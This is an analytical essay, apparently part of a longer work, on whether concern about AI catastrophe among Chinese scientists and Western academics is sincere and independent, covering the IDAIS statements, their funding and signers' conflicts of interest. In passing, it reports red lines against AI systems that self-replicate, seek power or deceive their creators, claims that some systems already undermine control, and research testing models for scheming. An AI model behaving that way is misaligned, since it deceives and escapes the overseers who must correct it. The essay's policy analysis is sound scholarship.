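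The Oxford signers wanted governments to register every model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of the developers. They also wanted red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. The signers said developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.

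The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has run the later dialogues, each with a different partner. The table covers the first four meetings and counts people who hold posts in China. It draws on the lists of signers from IDAIS and from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For some meetings, the two sources differ by a name or two.

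| Meeting | Partners | Signers based in China | Those signing for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | 4 of 19 | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, HongJiang Zhang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | 13 of 25 | Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Edward Tian |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 12 of 33 | Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
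| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 of 32 | Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Hu Naying, Gao Qiqi, Brian Tse, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong |

The 44 Chinese signatures come from 25 people. Only Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang signed all four statements. Zeng and HongJiang Zhang signed the first three, and Fu and Xue have signed since Beijing.

In Beijing the group drew up a list of red lines. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the signers wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day they took the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. The organisers, who did not name the officials, reported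 that they were enthusiastic.

The Venice recommendations, which Gardels printed in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, were about enforcement. States would set up an international body to bring their safety authorities together and make sure that each country registered its models and planned for emergencies. Developers of the most capable systems would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the chance of serious harm is low, like those engineers already write in other dangerous industries. The signers also wanted research funding that would eventually equal a third of all AI research and development, with part of it going to ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI. Research on checking claims matters most for rivals such as the United States and China, since neither would slow down based only on the other's word.

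Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025) points out that earlier statements had mostly put the risks in the future, whereas the Shanghai statement said some existing systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. The signers asked for safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, is not a neutral source, because its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

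The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the signers. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), is mainly about deliberate misuse of AI. The signers expected that, within a year, criminals and other non-state actors with few resources would have some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They thought some damage was already likely, and that biological attacks were the next danger. They asked for legally binding tests before release, identity checks on users of the most capable hacking models, and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Loss of control appears only near the end, as one of the broader risks that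 the trouble in cybersecurity should warn people about.

The London statement is still about AI catastrophe, since its signers had mass casualties and failing power grids in mind. But one clause is not enough to make it new evidence that Chinese scientists fear losing control of AI. The English text also differs from the official Chinese here, with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" where the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The exact wording of these documents is therefore not strong evidence.

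### One word for safety and security

Chinese documents on AI in general pose a larger translation problem, because the word *anquan* covers both "safety", usually protection from accidents, and "security", usually protection from enemies. The English version of the Oxford statement calls for audits of developers' "information security and model safety", and the Chinese version uses *anquan* for both "security" and "safety". A translator has to pick one English word each time, and a reader of the English can't see that there was a choice.

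This matters because Chinese officials have often used the word *anquan* for risks other than loss of control. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI require *anquan* assessments that are mainly about politically sensitive content. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership set the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Counting mentions of "AI safety" in government documents would therefore show a great deal of concern, much of it about censorship and hacking.

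The related word *kekong*, "controllable", is no more precise. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

More specific terms are a better guide than *anquan*. They include *shikong* (loss of control), *duiqi* (alignment, making an AI system pursue what people intend) and *shengcunxing fengxian* (existential risk). The Chinese text of the Oxford statement uses the term for existential risk and describes future systems escaping human control completely. The Chinese heading of the Shanghai statement refers to both alignment and human control. The ambiguity of *anquan* is therefore a reason to read official documents carefully, but it doesn't weaken the IDAIS statements much.

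### Five signers' careers

Critics who attribute concern about AI catastrophe to privilege may blame Western life or the computing profession, and how strongly a signature counts against their claim depends on which they blame. The five best-known signers from China differ considerably in their ties to both.

Andrew Yao spent more than thirty years in the United States. He earned doctorates in physics at Harvard and in computer science at the University of Illinois, taught at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, and won the Turing Award in 2000 for work on the theory of computation. He moved to Tsinghua in 2004 and later gave up his American citizenship to become a Chinese citizen. Many founders of Chinese AI companies studied in the undergraduate class named after him, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised him in a letter. Speaking in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that people had found a way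 to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

Ya-Qin Zhang, an electrical engineer, earned his doctorate at George Washington University, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and was president of the search company Baidu until 2019. He then founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The institute describes him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a category for scientists who aren't Chinese citizens.

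Xue Lan is the only one of the five who isn't a technologist. He has an engineering background, but his doctorate, from Carnegie Mellon, is in engineering and public policy, and he studies how governments manage science. He taught in Washington before joining Tsinghua in the 1990s. He advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. He also runs Schwarzman College, a master's programme at Tsinghua that takes about 80% of its students from abroad.

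Zeng Yi and Tang Jie built their careers in China. Zeng earned his doctorate at Beijing University of Technology and studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, sits on the national committee for AI governance, and served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. Tang earned his doctorate at Tsinghua, where he is now a professor. He founded the company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and was its chief scientist when he signed in Venice. He was also among the first signers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to its *Individual Signatories* list.

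Four of the five are therefore technologists, and the three with the longest Western careers are Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xue. Zeng and Tang are thus better counterexamples to the idea that the concern is Western. Tang's company sells large models, so a critic could suspect him of having the same motives as Sam Altman. Gardels wrote that only "a group of disinterested scientists" could correct the industry's recklessness, but the Venice signatories included Tang and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

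Zeng is the strongest individual example of concern from outside the West. He has no Western degree and no AI company, and he has been more explicit than most. In July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But he is an eminent AI researcher, so his example doesn't answer critics who distrust AI researchers rather than the West.

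### The reasons Zeng and Xue gave in Washington

Zeng and Xue explained their thinking at some length on 29 April 2026, during a public discussion held by the American senator Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill. The other panellists were Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript.

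Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Zeng sided with those who worry but gave no number of his own. He said that nobody has scientific evidence that a superintelligent system can be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so. Asked how AI could escape control, he said that people might hand decisions to it and then fail to see whether, when and how they should step in. Modern systems make this failure more likely because they process information too quickly for anyone to spot a problem in time.

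So far this is close to what Bengio or Russell would say. Zeng also made a mathematical argument that is weaker than it sounds. He cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved that some questions in mathematics and computing have no general method of solution, and inferred that a provably 100% safe AI may be impossible. Their results rule out a procedure that could check every possible program, but engineers can still prove things about one particular program and have done so for some critical software. The harder problem is defining "safe" mathematically for a system that acts in the world.

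Zeng also told Sanders that catastrophe doesn't require superintelligence, because "a misunderstanding of the current AI" could cause it. In his view, today's systems only process information and don't understand what people mean by love, yet companies encourage the public to believe that the systems understand, and sometimes that they have feelings. A journalist once told him that he was wrong to say that AI has no emotions. He thinks people who misjudge a machine like this won't know when or how it will hurt them.

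Critics of AI hype, some of whom make the privilege charge, have said much the same for years. Zeng shares their low opinion of current systems and Hinton's worry about later ones, which suggests he isn't simply repeating what Western colleagues told him. Many of those colleagues would reject his claim that current models understand nothing. Helen Longino holds that criticism from different assumptions makes a community more objective, and on that view Zeng's disagreement with his colleagues is more valuable than another signature would be.

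Zeng also disagreed openly with Krueger about the future. Krueger had pointed to the way people treat other animals as a sign of how a superintelligence might treat people. Zeng took the same comparison as a reason for people to behave better, and thinks a future AI could be "super altruistic". His institute sorted AI safety threats into 94 classes and found a counterpart in human behaviour for each, so he calls AI a mirror. He also drew on the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who taught that knowing and acting are one. Zeng's view is more hopeful than most Western accounts of superintelligence, but it is also vaguer, since he didn't explain how treating animals better would change the goals a machine learns.

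Xue, the policy scholar, talked about institutions. He said countries had failed to respond well because the risks were highly uncertain, the technology moved faster than government, and the leading AI powers were rivals. He asked Americans to drop the idea of a race with China and look for "safe zones", such as joint work on safety standards. He didn't describe how a catastrophe would happen. His remarks are good evidence that a senior Chinese adviser takes the subject seriously, but they don't add a technical judgement to those of the computer scientists.

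### Concern in China before 2023

Some Chinese experts were worried about AI catastrophe before 2023, which is evidence that Western campaigners did not introduce the concern to China that year. Singer and colleagues, who conducted dozens of interviews and read hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents, date the concern among Chinese technical experts to the late 2010s at the latest. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, argued in the China Computer Federation's magazine that researchers should not try to build "strong AI", a machine with a mind of its own, because it could threaten human survival. In 2019 the Beijing Academy of AI and several universities and companies issued the Beijing AI Principles, which encouraged continuing research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, and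 of superintelligence.

Liu Yuqing and colleagues treated the problem more technically in a Chinese journal in 2021. They traced the danger of AGI to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the possibility that a system would develop a will of its own. They proposed assessing a system by its ability, motivation and behaviour. The English title, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, translates *anquan* as "security", although much of the paper is about what an English-speaking researcher would call safety. Co-author Huang Tiejun signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing three years later, and another co-author, Gao Wen, had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018.

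The government adopted some of this language in the same year. The science ministry's expert committee, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that included a call to ensure that AI is always under human control. Government regulators focused more on recommendation algorithms and then on deepfakes.

These dates suggest that the Western organisers of 2023 didn't create the concern, but they don't show that Chinese researchers arrived at it alone. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Chinese in 2015, and Liu and colleagues' advice to select an AI system's motivations closely resembles one of the book's main proposals. Singer and colleagues describe both "international-borne ideas" about AI safety spreading into China and ideas "organically developing" within it, and both descriptions are probably true.

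### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris, several of the signers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing organisations, among them Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and research bodies under the industry ministry. Its listed address is at Tsinghua. Those who helped to build it include Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who has signed three of the IDAIS statements.

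At the launch, the association circulated a proposal that included agreed thresholds, meant to give early warning when an AI system might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Mentioning such risks was unusual by 2025. When France and India announced their own institutes a month earlier, neither country mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

In mid-2025, however, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, budget or research teams, and its website seemed to exist only in English. Unlike the British institute, it did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think that the founders' concern is genuine and that the government backed them mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. In July 2025 an official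 of the state planning commission publicly confirmed that the association had government support.

### Western organisers and Western money

Critics can most easily dismiss the Chinese signatures by saying that Western campaigners chose the people and paid for the meetings. The funding is not in dispute. The Safe AI Forum's *Our mission* describes the organisation as an American non-profit, and *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) explains that it shared FAR.AI's legal and financial structure until 2025. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker with a programme on AI risk, recommended two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a $500,000 gift for the dialogues in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of work on extinction risk. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*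 lists another $450,000 for 2025 and 2026.

That comes to about $2.1 million, more than three-quarters of it from donors who were already worried. The forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs, which is relevant to the accusation of marketing but not to this one. Organisers with such backers would naturally invite Chinese scientists who shared the concern or seemed open to it. They did not invite a cross-section of Chinese computer scientists, and nobody claims they did.

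The money can't easily explain why the signers hold their views. Zhou, Huang and Gao were writing about dangerous general AI before the Safe AI Forum existed, and Zeng warned the Security Council about extinction three months before the Oxford meeting. A trip to Venice would be little inducement to people such as Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Two of the four convenors work in Beijing, and Chinese institutions, including one that Yao heads, helped to host the second and fourth dialogues.

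The organisers probably influenced the wording. The dialogues are meant to produce a joint text, and a scientist who agrees with most of a draft will usually sign it. So it is reasonable to treat the signature of someone like Tang, who has said less elsewhere, as weak evidence of his view on any one clause, and to give more weight to what Yao and Zeng have said in their own words.

### The usefulness of the warnings to Beijing

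Another suspicion, which American politicians expressed after the Sanders panel, is that the warnings serve the Chinese state. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard, and a Washington Post editorial called Sanders's hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy.

Chinese diplomats find the subject useful. Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos in January 2025 against reckless competition between countries. Both wanted the UN to take the lead, which is China's usual position. Some of what the scientists say also fits the official line, such as Xue's appeal to help poorer countries build up their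 AI. Yao has argued that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

The most important official remark came on 17 July 2026, when Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati identifies the Chinese term for loss of control as *shikong*, and says that this is Xi's first known mention of it specifically about AI. In January he had applied the idea to future technologies in general.

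MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, summarised the speech as a warning from Xi that AI could escape human control. This goes further than the text, in which Xi doesn't say what would cause the loss of control. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that safety researchers do. She notes that Xi distinguished "inherent" risks from secondary ones, a possible hint that he has flaws in the models themselves in mind. Most of the speech was about growth, open-source software and aid to developing countries. An analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) took the speech as a signal to the Global South that China would be a reliable partner.

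Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, links the change to China's progress in AI. In Lu's account, decision-makers did not regard existential risk as imminent while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are close to the best in the world, leaders who want influence abroad have to engage with what others fear. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. A less cynical explanation also fits the timing, since a government has more reason to worry about powerful AI once its own companies are building it.

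All this is a good reason not to count Xi as a worried expert, but a weaker reason to discount the scientists. A government can use people who mean what they say, and sincere people are probably more persuasive. The signers' requests are a better test of their sincerity, and on open models they ask for things their government would rather not have. Chinese companies lead the world in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China notes that Xi reaffirmed his support for open source in the same speech, and that it gives China a chance to make other countries depend on its technology. The Oxford signers wanted governments to register open-source copies above the threshold. The London signers wrote that delaying a release matters particularly for the most advanced open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang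 signed both.

Fu Ying's record is more mixed. In an opinion piece on the launch of CnAISDA, she argued that open-source systems are safer because outsiders can find their faults, and she challenged Bengio's warnings about them. Five months later, she and Bengio signed the same statement in Shanghai. Of all the signers, she fits the diplomatic explanation best, because she is a former diplomat defending an industry in which China is strong.

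The test isn't perfect. The statements aren't binding, so scientists risk little by signing a demand the government dislikes, as long as the government doesn't mind them signing. Scientists in China also know roughly what they may say. We can infer from their warnings that they are worried and that the state tolerates or welcomes the worry, but it is hard to know what they would say if the state didn't.

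### How typical the signers are

Even if the signers are sincere and independent, most indications suggest that they are unusual. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic, call CnAISDA's outlook a minority position in a policy world mostly interested in development. Seven of the 25 Chinese signers of the first four statements come from Tsinghua. None came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot, four of the country's most important developers of large models, though Zhipu, ByteDance and the start-up Stepfun had people on the lists.

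Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. They promised mostly general measures, such as safety teams and testing, and the revised version mentions risks in "frontier fields" without saying what they are. A company could sign it without believing that loss of control is a real risk, so the signatures don't show broader concern about it.

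The World AI Conference provides a rough measure of how much attention the subject gets. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 the year before, at an event with more than 100 smaller forums. By this measure, safety was a respectable minority interest that was hardly growing, although 2025 was the first year that one of the main sessions was about safety.

Part of the reply to this objection is that the signers don't need to be typical. Zeng's concern refutes the claim that only Westerners worry, even if few people in Beijing share it. The signers also include China's only Turing Award winner and the head of one of its main AI companies, who know the technology well. And concern has appeared outside the IDAIS circle. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, first spoke publicly about such risks in July 2025, when he warned in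 Shanghai that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Three months earlier he had briefed the Politburo on AI. In Hong Kong, the philosopher Brian Wong argued for American and Chinese cooperation against extinction in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), though he was a Rhodes Scholar at Oxford and relied on Hinton's estimate of the danger.

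Chinese laboratories have also done technical work on the subject. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework that covers self-replication, scheming and AI research without human control, and its researchers tested 18 large models against it. Testing models takes much more time than signing a letter, so it is better evidence that at least some working researchers think the problem is real.

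China also has sceptics. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, said on stage with Elon Musk in Shanghai in 2019 that he did not think AI was a threat. Zhou accepted that strong AI would be a grave danger but doubted that it would arrive, writing in 2018 that mainstream researchers were not trying to build it and would not know how. He wrote this before large language models appeared, and many Chinese companies now name general AI as their goal.

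Some Chinese writers object to the framing instead. The Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads described "existential risks" from frontier models as American terminology. But its deputy director, Xiao Qian, has called for China and the United States to rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". The centre can therefore be quoted in support of either side, so it helps to check who wrote the sentence.

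## Checking whether academics are independent of the AI companies

The breadth reply relies on academics as well as Chinese scientists, and somewhat more than half of the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement are academics with no job at an AI company. But a university post doesn't make someone independent. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) use a standard definition of a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest tends to bias a person's judgement, and point out that the interest need not be financial. A professor could depend on a company for income, on philanthropists worried about AI for research grants, or on colleagues who all learned the subject from the same few books. Someone can be free of one of these influences but strongly affected by another, so it makes sense to check them separately.

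### Company pay

- Does the person get a salary, fees or research money from a company that builds AI?
- Do they own part of one?
- Would the warning help or hurt that company?

Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google for ten years while keeping a post at the University of Toronto. He resigned in May 2023, the month the extinction statement came out, and said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. At 75, he gave up less by resigning than a younger researcher would have. He was also an early investor in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models, but that investment would bias him towards alarm only if fear helps to sell AI.

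Yoshua Bengio has stayed at the Université de Montréal. Mila, the research institute he founded there, has taken grants from Google and other companies, so he has some financial ties to them. But he campaigns for laws that would constrain those companies, so their funding doesn't seem to determine his position. Stuart Russell has taught at Berkeley since 1986 and has the fewest commercial ties of the three.

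David Silver and Roger Grosse fail the first test because Silver worked for Google DeepMind and Grosse for Anthropic when the Center for AI Safety listed them as signers. Their university posts don't make them independent of those companies. They also risked little by signing, because their bosses had signed too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), Anthropic's signers included its chief executive, its president and two other co-founders.

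Giving up company pay to warn people is better evidence of conviction than never having received it. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. But resignations have their own selection problem, because contented employees don't announce that they are staying.

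### Grants for AI safety work

Philanthropists paid for much of the field that studies AI catastrophe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how several overlapping groups merged into one epistemic community, a network of experts who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups were all interested in existential risk, longtermism, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Ahmed and colleagues studied four ways the community recruits people and develops its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine an American computer science student who joins a campus reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, chooses a career on the community's advice, and ends up building language models at a company.

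In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided a large amount of money. His Future Fund paid for organisations, research and media projects, and closed when FTX went bankrupt that November. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement the following May, had received $6.5 million from FTX.

The field now has other backers. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and offered about $40 million for technical safety research that year. Bengio started a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025 with Anthropic and Amazon among its partners, and OpenAI added money in early 2026. An academic who has never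 worked for an AI company may therefore still receive money from one through a safety grant.

Even the older philanthropic money was never fully separate from the industry. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, took part in it. FTX invested about $500 million in the company a year later. The overlap could soon be much larger. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If even a small part of that goes to AI safety, people who got rich from an AI company could become the main funders of research into whether such companies are dangerous.

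Useful questions about grants include:

- Who pays for the person's laboratory, staff and students?
- Did the worry come before the money?
- Would the money stop if they changed their mind?
- Does the donor own part of an AI company?

Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016 with a grant of about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, so it would be awkward for him to say he no longer saw a problem. But his worry is much older than the grant. His 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig already had a section on what would happen if AI researchers succeeded.

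Open Philanthropy gave Bengio's institute $2.4 million for research on AI risk in 2017, but he remained unconcerned about extinction for another six years, which suggests that the grant didn't change his mind. LawZero's funding arrived two years after he did change it, though the money may make him slower to change it back. Hinton is retired and has no laboratory that depends on such grants.

### Shared assumptions

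A scholar could refuse all of this money and still get every argument from people who accept it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* criticizes researchers worried about existential risk for building their own intellectual world outside the universities, and says they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems. Jecker and colleagues call the utilitarian ethics behind longtermism characteristically Western, and contrast it with traditions in which moral reasoning starts from a person's ties to family and community.

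To check for shared assumptions, one can ask:

- Where did the person first meet the argument?
- Do they disagree with the field about anything important?
- Have they answered a critic with different training?

Russell does worst on the first question because he helped to create the assumptions. Bengio came to the subject late, but he now convenes IDAIS with Russell, and the two make similar arguments. Hinton also came late, with his own reason for concern. He noticed that copies of a digital network can pool what they learn almost at once, while people share knowledge slowly through language, and he concluded that digital intelligence might be better.

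The basic worry is also older than the field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. At the end of his textbook, Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, cited Wiener on the danger that a system will optimize the goal it was given instead of the one its designers wanted. Barto did not need a web forum or a grant from a cryptocurrency exchange to find the idea.

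| Signers | Company pay | Safety grants | Shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | No salary since 2023; early investor in Cohere | Doesn't depend on them | Came late, with an argument of his own |
| Bengio | No salary; his institute takes company grants | Depends on them for LawZero | Came late, now close to Russell |
| Russell | Few ties | Depends on them for his center | Helped to create them |
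| Silver and Grosse | Company salaries when listed | Less relevant, since a company paid them | Grosse worked on alignment; Silver's main field was reinforcement learning |

The pay column is most relevant to the claim that the warnings are marketing. The last column is more relevant to the charge of privilege, and the professors' entries in it are mixed.

### Signers from other disciplines

Scholars in other fields may well have different assumptions, but working in another field doesn't guarantee it. The philosopher Huw Price, for example, co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees.

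Nick Couldry and Hugh Gusterson are more surprising signers, because both are known for criticising powerful institutions. Couldry, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, developed the idea of data colonialism with Ulises Mejias in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), arguing that companies now appropriate human life as data, much as colonial powers appropriated land and labour. Gusterson, an anthropologist, studied nuclear weapons designers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California. In *Nuclear Rites* (1996), he described how nuclear tests served as initiation rites for young scientists, and how each successful test strengthened their feeling that they had the weapons under control.

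It would be hard to accuse either man of advertising for Silicon Valley. Gusterson also understands, as most computer scientists don't, how clever people in a closed laboratory become comfortable with what they are building. That is relevant to whether one should trust AI developers' confidence.

But we can't tell from their signatures which danger they had in mind. Couldry could sign because he wants to limit corporate power, and Gusterson because he wants treaties like those on nuclear weapons, even if neither expects an AI to escape control. Neither has special knowledge of whether a future model would resist correction. Both have been professors at Western universities, so their signatures are evidence that concern extends beyond technologists, but not that it extends beyond the West.

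### Different motives for signing the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, asked people why they had signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They report in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that they sent 143 emails, mostly to the earliest signers, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people.

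Hardly any of them had expected a pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". He signed because leading people in technology were saying for the first time that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, but expected the letter to have some public impact. Alan Winfield, a British professor of robot ethics, was angry about careless engineering and the treatment of content moderators in Kenya. By contrast, James Koppel, a software researcher, thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI.

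The interviews included people working outside the West, who might be cited as evidence that concern extends beyond Western technologists. Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa worried about voice-cloning scams, mass unemployment, and people using AI to make toxic agents that could kill many people. He also worried that society might have only one chance to get some things right. Alejandro Bernardin, a biologist in Santiago, talked about jobs and about a single company taking all the money. On this evidence, Rosman counts as someone concerned about AI catastrophe, but Bernardin probably doesn't.

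The interviews were coursework with a small sample, and about three-quarters of the people emailed did not contribute. The letter also offered more reasons to sign than the extinction statement, which mentions only one danger, so it would be wrong to assume that most of the statement's signers privately disagreed with it. But the interviews show that some eminent people will sign a text they largely reject if they like its likely effect, and that nobody can tell from the list of signers who did so.

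### Whether warnings serve the companies

Critics who call talk of extinction a sales pitch say it attracts investment and distracts from present harms. It may also attract recruits, and it encourages licensing rules that only large firms can afford.

The usual reply to the claim that AI companies stoke fear in order to get regulated is that most executives who would profit have stayed silent about the risk of catastrophe or dismissed it. Musk was the main exception in late 2024, after two years in which the largest technology companies had gained enormously in value. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about general AI arriving. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, which would be strange if they wanted to be regulated.

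Sam Altman doesn't clearly fit either account. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a very successful product, he was saying that he didn't think we would all go extinct. If fear sold chatbots, his warnings should have become stronger. A critic could answer that OpenAI used fear while it needed recruits and donors, and stopped once it had customers. The charge of exploiting fear may therefore be fair to OpenAI in its early years but wrong about the industry.

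### The slowdown calls and the statement on Anthropic

The argument from silence weakened on 12 September 2026. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down, a few days after Coxon had accused them of "gambling with our lives", and that Altman and Musk quickly agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers.

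A joint slowdown appeals to both worried and cynical executives. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but if they all slow down together, it keeps its place and may find it easier to hold off newcomers. We would learn more about a company's motives from what it gives up on its own. Anthropic had promised to pause under certain conditions regardless of what its rivals did, but it dropped those commitments in February 2026. That looks bad, although someone who sincerely believed that rivals were less careful might also refuse to stop alone.

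The September calls followed a July 2026 open letter in which more than 1,100 people at AI companies, nearly half of them at Anthropic, asked for ways to control the pace of AI development. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Almost a quarter of the signers withheld their names, which suggests that some thought signing could hurt them.

In November the Center for AI Safety, whose extinction statement Amodei had signed in 2023, organised a statement against his company, Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center also says that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors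 as one of its main advantages. This is the best recent evidence for the hype argument, because Anthropic warns the public about the same technology it promotes to stock market investors. But it doesn't show that the warnings brought in the money, since investors may have bought the shares in spite of them.

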